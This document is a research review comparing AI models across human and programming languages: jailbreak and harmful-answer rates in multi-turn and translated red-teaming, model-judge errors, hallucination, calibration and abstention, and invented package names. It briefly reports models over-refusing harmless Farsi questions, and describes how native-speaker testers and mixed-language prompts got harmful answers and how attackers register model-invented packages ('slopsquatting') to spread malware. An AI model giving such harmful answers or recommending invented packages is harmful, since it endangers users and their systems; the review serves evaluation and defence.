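The exercise is limited because most results come from a single run, several languages had only one annotator, and the testing dates from February 2025 or earlier. It does at least show that gaps between languages can be very large for particular kinds of request even when the average gap is modest.

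### Where the model judge went wrong

The judge's labels differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, the rate was at most 5%. Scarcity of data does not explain this order, since far more data is available in Japanese than in Swahili.

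Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then went on to give harmful information. Japan's detailed counts show how much this matters. For each model, they cover 400 answers to the prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
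| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, the judge recognized | 67 | 150 |

The judge never rejected an answer that people found acceptable, so all its errors made the models look safer. It rated 10% of Model 1's answers and 3% of Model 2's as unacceptable. The human verdicts raised these figures to 20% and 7.5%.

If a judge misses more harmful answers in one language than another, it can hide a real safety gap or create a false one. The overall disagreement rates measure this problem only roughly because they combine mistakes about harm with mistakes about refusal. In French, for example, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often about what counted as a refusal.

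Refusals are hard to recognize partly because they take different forms in different languages. English refusals often begin with "I cannot", while Farsi refusals tended to start with an explanation or just offer a legal alternative. The judge usually missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the response. It also missed a Swahili refusal that opened with the words for "Sorry, I can't". A test that measures only refusals would therefore make a model look less safe in a language where it declines politely.

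Human verdicts have problems too. Four reviewers in Korea often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Annotators could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have drawn them towards the judge's view, in which case the true rate of disagreement with the judge is higher than the published one.

The choice of judge also affects results. Qin and colleagues had three models grade the same answers to a second set of 500 requests in ten languages. Qwen3 8B's average failure rate was 22.1% with GPT-4o as the judge, 19.6% with GLM-5.2 and 17.2% with GPT-5.5. All three judges agreed on 85% of the answers in the wider comparison. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of a sample, but they read English machine translations, so they couldn't reliably judge whether the original Swahili or Javanese made sense.

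### Longer conversations and native-speaker testers

Models were much less robust in longer conversations than with single requests. Marx and Dunaiski tested longer conversations using 55 examples from a public collection in which people had obtained harmful answers from a model in English. They first ran these as fixed scripts on all seven models, using machine translation for the four African languages. Native speakers then pursued the same goals with three of the models, correcting the opening translation and adapting to the model's replies.

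| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Harmful, scripted (seven models) | Harmful, human testers (three models) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69% | 89% | +20 |
| Swahili | 0.0095% | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| Zulu | 0.0011% | 49% | 62% | +13 |
| Xhosa | 0.0007% | 46% | 58% | +12 |

The high rates in English show that these models' weakness in longer conversations is not specific to low-resource languages. In the scripted test, English rates ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. These rates may be inflated relative to those in other languages, though, because every conversation in the collection had originally succeeded in English.

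In Zulu and Xhosa, the scripts produced fewer harmful answers but more irrelevant or garbled ones. Marx and Dunaiski reasonably conclude that the lower rates do not reflect stronger safeguards. They also argue, on weaker evidence, that translation quality is the critical factor, citing the rise in the average rate from 59.8% with scripts to 75.8% with human testers.

The two averages are not directly comparable. The first gives each language equal weight, and weighting the human testers' results the same way gives 72.1% instead of 75.8%. The first also covers all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, while the human testers talked only to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Some of the increase may come from leaving out the more resistant models.

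Rates rose slightly less in Zulu and Xhosa than in English, where the scripts needed no translation. This suggests that better translation was not the main reason for the increase. The human testers could adapt to each reply, which may explain the increase in English, Zulu and Xhosa. Only Afrikaans had a larger increase than English.

Testers' success rates also varied widely, from 29% to 79% in Zulu and from 37% to 74% in Xhosa, so the average for either language depended heavily on who took part. Only one person tested Swahili, in ten conversations with each model.

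Marx and Dunaiski also report strong correlations, of 0.87 to 0.92, between translation quality and the rate of harmful answers. They measured quality by translating each prompt back into English and comparing the result with the original. But the languages with the worst translations, Zulu and Xhosa, also have the least text online, and models probably understand them least. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of a bad translation from the effect of a model's poor grasp of the language. Even with native speakers, the rates of harmful answers in Zulu and Xhosa stayed 26 and 30 points below the English rate, which suggests that the models' weak command of the languages was part of the reason for the gap.

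The study may also understate how much translation matters in less careful tests. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts that scored well above average on all three quality measures, which left 47 of MultiJail's requests and 55 of the 537 conversations in the collection. These prompts may be simpler than the ones they excluded. A test that used every machine translation would include many more distorted requests, and some answers would be harmless only because the translation had changed the question.

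### Scripts, mixed languages and over-refusal

A language's script might affect refusal because models often split text in rarer scripts into many small fragments, which Lemofouet and colleagues link to weaker representations of meaning. However, the MultiJail results for small open models don't consistently show more failures in non-Latin scripts. Llama 2 7B failed on an average of 32% of requests in the five languages with non-Latin scripts and 12% in the five with Latin scripts. Llama 3 8B failed more often in the Latin-script languages, averaging 30% compared with 13% in the others, mainly because it did so badly in Swahili and Javanese.

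These averages compare different languages, so they can't isolate the effect of script. Isolating it would require making the same requests in one language but two scripts, such as Telugu in its own script and in Latin letters. People often mix the two online, but the joint exercise did not compare them. Its teams found stray scripts in the answers, including Devanagari, Cyrillic and Chinese characters in replies to Telugu prompts and some Cyrillic in replies to Farsi prompts. Western names in the Farsi prompts also caused difficulty by mixing left-to-right and right-to-left text, which may explain some of the apparent weakness in Farsi.

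Many people also mix languages in ordinary speech. Lemofouet and colleagues cite attack success rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4 when requests mixed several languages. The mixtures were artificial, so the rates may not apply to how a bilingual speaker in Nairobi, for example, combines Swahili and English.

Evidence on over-refusal is mostly qualitative. In the joint exercise, Model A was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English, and in Farsi it often refused harmless questions. Malay answers were sometimes more cautious than English ones and sometimes less, with no clear trend. The institutes' prompts included some harmless ones, but Vij and colleagues do not report how often the models refused those in each language. The overall refusal rates don't show this either, because they combine refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

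Translation can make a model appear to over-refuse. One prompt asked a model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version of the prompt spelled the word "Helo", and the model declined because "Helo" is not an English word. An automatic count would have recorded this as a refusal, although it had nothing to do with safety.

### What translated prompts can and cannot show

Translated prompts work best for detecting large differences in how a model handles blunt requests for things that are harmful everywhere. Each request has the same goal in every language, and researchers can compare many languages at modest cost. Translated prompts are much less reliable for detecting small differences, because a single word can change how harmful a request sounds. In the joint exercise, the Malay version of a prompt about forging someone's handwriting used *menyalin*, which means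 "copy". A model that answered the Malay prompt but refused the English one would not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay.

Accurate translation does not remove every difference. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, had two native speakers translate 363 harmful scenarios from English into Mexican Spanish, with a third to check them. Each scenario had a text-only version and one with an image. Panels of nine native speakers per language rated the answers, counting any that seemed even mildly harmful as a success for the attacker:

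| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Overall | 27.8% | 22.6% |

The models were safer overall in Spanish than in English. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish, so English results alone would have given the wrong ranking for Spanish speakers.

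The reason for the lower Spanish rates is less clear. The original testers had written their prompts to succeed in English, and persuasive wording may be less effective in translation. Ford and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because prompts with a harmful image became more effective in Spanish. They also argue that more lenient Spanish-speaking raters would have lowered every model's rate, whereas Qwen Omni's rose. This rules out uniform leniency, but the raters could still have judged particular kinds of content differently.

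The legal or cultural meaning of some requests also differs between countries. The Cantonese annotator worked in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt meant to test copyright protection was therefore harmless under Canadian law, and refusing it would have been a mistake. Formality matters too. The Farsi prompts were written in formal language, which differs substantially from the informal Farsi that many speakers would use with a chatbot.

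Prompts that native speakers write from scratch avoid many of these problems but, as in Faruna's test, they don't exactly match the English prompts. LinguaSafe, a set of safety tests in 12 languages, combines translated, adapted and original prompts, so researchers can check whether a gap appears in all three types.

Original prompts are also the only way to cover harms that have no English counterpart. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. An English test translated into Hausa, however accurately, would be unlikely to include a question about those products.

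## Fabrication and confidence across human languages

Studies disagree about whether models make more things up in languages with less data. The evidence on confidence is more consistent. Models are usually better calibrated in English than in other languages, although the gap doesn't always widen as data gets scarcer.

### Two studies with opposite results

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated how often 11 small open models from six families fabricate in 30 languages. It found no relationship between the share of fabricated tokens and a language's presence online, measured by either its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The lowest rate was 5.8% of tokens in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and the highest was 16.8% in Hebrew. The models produced more fabricated tokens in total in high-resource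 languages, but only because they wrote longer answers in those languages.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found a clear relationship in four languages. All five of their open models did best in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. These are the shares of answers with at least one fabricated token:

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
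|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Larger models fabricated much less in Icelandic than the smallest one, but even the 70B model fabricated about six times as often in Icelandic as in English.

Both teams used a detector, a model trained to mark the fabricated tokens in an answer, and trained it on text in which an OpenAI model had planted errors. Otherwise the two designs have little in common:

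| | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer at length from memory | Answer from a supplied article that contains the exact answer |
| Reference text | Opening section of a Wikipedia article, shown only to the detector | The supplied Wikipedia article |
| Detector | One 8B model for all 30 languages | A separate 140-million-parameter model for each language |
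| Models tested | 11, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Correction for detector errors | Yes | No |

### What might explain the disagreement

Thoresen and Smart also calculated rates per token, and these rose in the same order, so the unit of counting doesn't explain the increase. Qwen3 14B's per-token rate was 1% in English, 3% in German, 8% in Danish and 17% in Icelandic. They warn that models split words in rarer languages into more tokens, which could inflate the rates. But the extra tokens add to the total as well as to the fabricated count, so they shouldn't raise a per-token rate much. The per-answer rate is more likely to be inflated, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm.

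Model size doesn't explain why the two studies disagree either. Thoresen and Smart found a gap between English and Icelandic at every size they tested, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no link between fabrication and a language's resources in any of their models.

Detector errors matter more. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues adjusted for them with this formula:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{P \times D}{R \times N}$$

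$D$ is the number of tokens the detector flagged and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tokens that are fabricated, and recall, $R$, is the share of fabricated tokens that the detector flags. In Hebrew, precision was 83% but recall was only 33%, so the formula multiplied the flagged share by 2.5, compared with 1.2 in Sindhi. Without this correction, the rates would be roughly 6.7% in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, so most of the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest rates comes from the correction.

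The adjustment is right only if the detector performs the same on natural errors as on planted ones. Human annotators checked this in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Using their labels instead of the planted errors lowers the German estimates by about a quarter and raises the Arabic and Turkish ones by about a tenth. The two sets of estimates were strongly correlated across the five languages and three models (r = 0.83). But all five languages have plenty of data, and nobody has made the same check in Sindhi.

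Thoresen and Smart did not correct for their detector's false alarms, so each one counts as a fabrication. They report almost the same detector accuracy for Danish and German, so the gap between those two languages is probably real. They give no accuracy figure for Icelandic, and detectors often get worse as data gets scarcer. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes a detector that scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test, but did less well in Bangla and worst in Amharic. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, models were best at spotting fabrications in English and worst in Hindi.

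The two studies also have only one language in common, German. The 30-language estimate leaves out English, so it can't show whether English has an advantage. It also leaves out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. If models fabricate most in the languages they handle worst, these four are the most likely to show it.

The most important difference is probably the task. Answering from a supplied article mainly tests reading, while answering from memory tests knowledge. A model that reads Icelandic poorly may give an answer the article doesn't support. For answers from memory, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked different questions in each language, drawn from that language's Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones.

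Long answers from memory are also harder to grade. The detector learned to flag statements that the reference text didn't confirm, so it may have counted true details as fabrications. The team's estimates also don't measure how much of the requested information an answer contained, so a vague or repetitive answer can have a low fabrication rate without being useful. When the team read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model, 10% repeated words or sentences.

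The two results are therefore compatible. Thoresen and Smart provide fairly good evidence that models stick less closely to a source in Danish than in German, and probably less closely still in Icelandic. The 30-language estimate is weaker evidence that fabrication from memory is unrelated to the amount of data. To settle this, researchers would need to ask the same questions in every language, with and without the article, and have native speakers check the detector.

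Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models whose developers listed more supported languages fabricated more (r = 0.88). With only six model families to compare, this could easily be a coincidence.

### How far confidence falls with accuracy

A model that is well calibrated in English but less accurate in another language stays calibrated there only if its confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. If its confidence doesn't change, it will be overconfident by the amount its accuracy fell.

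Models seem to lower their confidence too little when working outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models and found that confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. In English, average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points. Outside English, the mismatch was modest but widespread, reaching 3.5 points in Swahili and 2.7 in Thai and Tamil. It came mainly from knowledge questions. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points.

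Even a small mismatch between confidence and accuracy can matter when a system accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. With a threshold chosen on English questions, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10% in Tamil, although the system accepted fewer answers. Adjusting confidence separately for each language reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%, but this requires several hundred questions with known answers in every language.

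A shared threshold can also disadvantage English. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated a system that answers with a small model and sends the half of questions with the lowest confidence to a larger one. They tested three pairs of models on three tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. On average, the system sent 44% of English questions and 53% of Bangla questions to the larger model. Sending the same share of questions from each language would have raised English accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the other three by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

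The small models' confidence was least useful on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. Depending on the model, 63% to 86% of the most confident fifth of answers were wrong. Low confidence was also little better than chance at identifying the errors that a larger model would correct.

### English compared with other languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions that people had translated from English into 14 languages. They took a model's confidence to be the probability it gave to its chosen option. Their high-resource average includes English, which the table below separates out. Each cell gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

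| Model | English | Other high-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% (61%) | 23.8% (45%) | 23.0% (36%) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% (57%) | 24.7% (51%) | 29.6% (38%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% (66%) | 16.8% (54%) | 27.1% (35%) |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% (73%) | 24.8% (53%) | 30.0% (30%) |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% (54%) | 30.8% (32%) | 38.8% (15%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 9.1% (47%) | 18.4% (35%) | 36.6% (18%) |

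The low-resource group consists of Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. Five of the six models were worse calibrated in this group than in the high-resource languages other than English. The exception, Llama, was well calibrated in English and about equally poorly calibrated in the other two groups.

The lowest accuracies, Mistral's 0.1% in Bengali and the DeepSeek model's 1.1% in Korean, are far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The models probably often failed to produce a valid answer letter. If so, their ECE partly reflects a problem with the format.

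Training on more languages may improve calibration outside English. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 119 languages, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) 1.6 points higher in other languages than in English. The gap was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, and 18.5 points for Llama. Qwen3 also had twice as much training data as Qwen2.5, so the number of languages may not be the reason for its smaller gap.

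ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Outside English, Llama was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 35% and an accuracy of 41%. Aya was overconfident in every group, including English. Overconfidence is the more serious failure of honesty because it makes wrong answers look reliable, though underconfidence may lead people to ignore good answers.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama's second-best ECE, 8.2%, was in Yoruba, where it got only 27% of the questions right, barely better than guessing. Its average confidence was close to that, at 29%. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means that confidence doesn't help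 tell them apart. Llama's AUROC was 80% in English and 58% in Yoruba.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simulation that a method that always reports the same confidence can get a perfect ECE but an AUROC of only 50%. An ECE for a low-resource language is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and AUROC.

A model's intermediate layers may help recover some of the missing calibration. Zhou and colleagues looked at the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer. Llama's calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but peaked a few layers earlier in most other languages. Averaging the better-calibrated layers for each language reduced Llama's mean ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% without further training.

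Zhou and colleagues suggest that training focused on English adapts the last layers to English and makes them less suited to other languages. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the training. Their method also needs questions with known answers in each language to choose the layers, and such questions are scarce in low-resource languages.

### Four ways to measure confidence

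Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They gave 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. From best to worst calibrated, the measures ranked as follows:

| Rank | Measure | How it works |
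|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token probability | The probability the model gives to its chosen option |
| 2 | Consistency | How often the model gives the same answer in ten attempts |
| 3 | Verbal hedge | A phrase such as "possibly", converted to a probability using people's ratings |
| 4 | Stated number | A percentage in the model's answer |

Models tended to state their confidence in multiples of five. They sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer, which makes little sense with four options, because a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Asking a model to describe its confidence as well as answer also made its underlying probabilities less calibrated, raising their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to 0.28.

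Averaged across methods and models, English had the best calibration and accuracy, and its lead was statistically significant over every language except French. Higher accuracy explained only part of the lead in calibration, since language still made a difference after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy, model and method. All seven languages have plenty of data, so the results don't show how the four measures would rank in Swahili or Yoruba. Post-training may add a further problem there, since *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that it can raise confidence in low-resource languages while barely improving accuracy.

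### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Multiple-choice tests make calibration easy to measure because every answer is right or wrong and the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to a single letter. Most people, however, ask chatbots open questions. The model then has to produce the answer instead of recognizing it, and no single probability represents its confidence.

Terranova and colleagues repeated part of their test without the answer options, using five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The ranking changed, and verbal hedges had a slightly better ECE (0.49) than average token probability (0.54). A sentence can consist of very predictable words and still be false, so token probabilities in open answers partly measure fluency. Neither method worked well, since only about a quarter of the answers were right and both measures had an AUROC of about 56%, barely better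 than chance.

The gap between English and other languages also remains in open answers. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama on factual questions and school mathematics, using four measures of confidence. On the factual questions, the average expected calibration error was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages. On mathematics, it was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in other languages.

In Bengali, Llama solved 18% of the mathematics problems and had an ECE of 66% on one measure. Underconfidence can't explain an error that large, because a model that was right 18% of the time and had no confidence in any of its answers would have an ECE of only 18%. Llama must have been highly confident in many wrong solutions, although it tended to be underconfident on multiple-choice questions in languages other than English. The type of test can therefore affect the direction of the error as well as its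 size.

Standard multiple-choice tests also rarely let a model say that it doesn't know, so they can't measure abstention.

### How people interpret hedges

Hedges are useful only if readers understand them as intended. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with different levels of certainty in each of the seven languages. Up to ten native speakers per language read 80 of these answers and estimated a range for the model's confidence that each was correct. Across all levels of certainty, the average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese.

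The differences were largest at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher estimates than the others for the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower estimates for the most certain ones. A phrase that conveys suitable doubt in English might therefore sound too confident when translated into Italian.

Speakers of the same language can disagree too. For 25% of the Japanese answers, the estimates fell into two groups with no overlap, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. One Japanese answer meant roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be A." Readers disagreed about whether its two hedges together indicated almost no confidence or moderate doubt.

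These comparisons don't isolate the effect of language, because the hedges were not translations of one another. GPT-5 mini may have written answers that sounded less doubtful in Italian than in Japanese. Terranova and colleagues also excluded raters who gave low estimates for answers meant to sound certain, or high estimates for answers meant to sound doubtful. The exclusions removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and may have removed some real differences in interpretation along with careless ratings.

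### Abstaining from unsolvable problems

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested whether models recognize mathematics problems that have no solution. They translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants from English into French and Greek. In one variant, a town has 1,000 residents in one sentence and 900 in another. A model should abstain here instead of inventing an answer, as it should when it lacks factual knowledge, although recognizing a contradiction is different from recognizing a gap in knowledge.

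A model may abstain on more unsolvable problems because it has become better at telling them from solvable ones, or just because it abstains more readily. Suppose a hypothetical model abstains on 30% of unsolvable problems and 5% of solvable ones. If those rates change to 40% and 3%, it has become better at telling the two apart. If they change to 60% and 35%, it abstains on more unsolvable problems but also on many solvable ones that it should attempt. A test with only unsolvable problems would make the second change look like the bigger improvement.

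When given a standard instruction to solve the problem, two Qwen3 models abstained on more of the unsolvable problems and fewer of the solvable ones in Greek than in English, although they solved fewer problems in Greek. Weaker performance in a language therefore doesn't always mean worse abstention. Even so, the Qwen3 models abstained on only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and the other models did so even less often.

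All six models abstained much more when the instruction said that a problem might be unsolvable. With that instruction, Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models abstained on a similar share of unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek, but they wrongly abstained on solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data included very little Greek, was much better at abstaining correctly in English.

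Developers had adapted one version of this Llama model to French and another to Greek. Under the same instruction, each abstained on more unsolvable problems in its new language than in English, but also on more solvable ones. Adaptation seems to have made the models more likely to abstain in the new language without clearly improving their ability to distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones.

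Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. A single classifier for all three languages worked at least as well as separate ones, which suggests that the models represent solvability in largely the same way across these languages. The classifier was most accurate in English, but the models' responses didn't always match its predictions more often in English. For Qwen3 4B, responses matched predictions in 69% of cases in English and 73% in both French and Greek. For the original Llama model, agreement fell from 54% in English to 50% in Greek. The differences for the other models were not statistically significant.

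Zoumpoulidi and colleagues interpret lower agreement as a less faithful report of what the model internally believes. A simpler explanation for the lower agreement in English may be that the model's internal signal that a problem is unsolvable is clearer in English. If a model tries to solve nearly every problem, a classifier that is better at spotting unsolvable ones will disagree with it more often.

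## Invented packages counted by programming language

A registry lookup shows whether a package exists, so researchers can count invented packages without a detector, model judge or translation. This avoids many of the measurement problems that affect human languages. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, RubyGems for Ruby and crates.io for Rust. Identifying which words in an answer are package names is harder, and probably causes some of the disagreements between studies.

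### How the counting works

Researchers give a model thousands of programming tasks. Some are real questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and others were written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers then extract the package names from the answers and look up each one in the registry as it stood on a fixed date, because someone may later register an invented name and make it look real. The registry also has to match the language of the task. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended `ecmwfr`, which exists in R but not in Python, for a Python task involving weather data.

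There are two common ways to turn the results into a rate. The rate per mention is the share of all package names that are invented, and the rate per program is the share of programs with at least one invented name. Suppose two models each write ten programs:

| | Names in total | Invented names | Rate per mention | Programs affected | Rate per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 6 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
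| Model B | 30 | 6 | 20% | 6 | 60% |

Counting invented packages per mention rather than per program can change which model looks best. Among the five newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention (5.02%) but the lowest per program (2.15%), mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

### Why an invented name is a security risk

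An attacker who registers a package name that a model invented can run malicious code on the computer of anyone who installs the package. Security researchers call this tactic *slopsquatting*. Attackers can find invented names by asking a popular model many programming questions. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. A coding agent that installs packages by itself increases the danger. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that the malicious code could then steal data from the agent's environment and spread to other systems.

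The attack works only if models repeat the names they invent, and they often do. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and did not come back at all for 39%. Most names came from only one model, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found 104 that all five models it tested had invented. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' products.

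Attacks of this kind still seem rare. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. A list of the 104 names that all five models invented was public by mistake for most of that time, but only one of those names was registered, about the same 1% rate as for unpublished names. Old malware may be a more immediate concern, since at least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

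### Three counts of Python and JavaScript

In the first large count of invented packages, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average share of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models. All 14 models tested in both JavaScript and Python invented packages more often in JavaScript, with an average rate of 21.3% compared with 15.8% in Python.

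*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, running 91 prompts per language five times each. The share of answers with at least one invented package was 14.7% in JavaScript, 23.1% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. These percentages can't be compared directly with rates per package mentioned, but the ranking of the languages is still informative. Nine of the 11 models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues had found.

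In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the first study's prompts on five newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages per mention, at 3.63%, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the middle at 4.80%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least for this model. The models' rates were between 4.4% and 6.0% in Python and between 1.7% and 2.9% in JavaScript, again the reverse of the first study's order. The gap between the languages was wider when measured per program, with rates of 3.9% to 5.9% in Python and 0.6% to 1.1% in JavaScript.

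### What reversed

The 2026 repeat suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming patterns better than Python's more varied ones, but nobody has tested this. Krishna and colleagues also found Python worse with models from 2024, so newer models can't be the whole explanation.

A change in the counting method probably explains part of the difference. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model to list packages, once for the program it had written and once for the original task. Their instructions for the second list required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model that followed them had to name one even if the task needed none. The 2026 repeat took names only from import statements and install commands, so an answer that used no packages added nothing to the count.

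This could also explain a second reversal. In the original study, 29 of the 30 combinations of model and language had higher rates on Stack Overflow questions than on tasks written from package descriptions. The repeat used the same prompts, but all five models had lower rates on Stack Overflow questions. Stack Overflow questions are the least likely to need a package, so a method that forces a model to name one should inflate their rate the most.

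Forced lists may not fully explain the difference between JavaScript and Python, though. Both studies also counted the install commands that models wrote unprompted. In the original data, 10 of the 14 models invented a larger share of the names in these commands for JavaScript than for Python, although some of the models' JavaScript commands contained fewer than 100 names in total.

Counting from code is also biased, this time against Python. A Python programmer installs `beautifulsoup4` but writes `import bs4`, whereas JavaScript imports normally use the package's own name. A naive check would therefore count some correct Python imports as inventions. The repeat corrected for about 1,150 common mismatches, which removed between 144 and 207 false inventions per model, but rarer mismatches still inflate the count.

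Which language has more invented packages can even depend on how a model chooses each token. Across the eight small models that Djire and colleagues tested, JavaScript's average rate was slightly higher than Python's under ordinary settings (23.4% versus 22.2%) but slightly lower when the models always chose the most likely next token (18.2% versus 19.4%). It would be premature to call either language inherently worse until someone applies both ways of extracting package names to the same answers.

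### Ruby and Rust

The four-language study by Djire and colleagues is the best evidence that models invent more packages in less common languages. They used registry lists from March 4, 2026, and 1,000 tasks per language that GPT-4o mini wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Weighting each model equally, the average rates of invented packages were 35.1% in Ruby and 38.2% in Rust, well above those in Python and JavaScript. In the three model families with two sizes, the larger model's overall rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's.

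Djire and colleagues also corrected an error in earlier counts, which had treated standard library modules as invented packages. Python's `os` and `json`, for example, come with the language, so they don't need to be in the registry. With all the names counted together, the correction lowered Python's rate from 32.3% to 24.7% and Ruby's from 40.4% to 38.2%, which widened the gap between them from about 8 points to 13.5.

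A larger study of Rust alone is harder to interpret. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. They classed 22.2% of the 48,494 crate (Rust package) names in the answers as invented, with rates from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. Model size seemed to make no difference. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion.

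The counting method may explain why such a tiny model appears to know Rust's crates better than Claude 4 Opus does. Zheng and colleagues looked for names followed by `::`, which Rust programs put after modules and types as well as crates. About 45% of the supposed inventions were standard-library modules such as `thread`. Zheng and colleagues think the model confused these modules with crates, but `thread::spawn` is correct Rust if the program has already imported the module. Other names, such as `httpresponse` and `servicebuilder`, look like types from real crates written in lowercase, and `myenum` looks like something the program defined itself. A few of the most frequent names, including `tu32` and `thashset`, look like ordinary type names with a stray letter in front.

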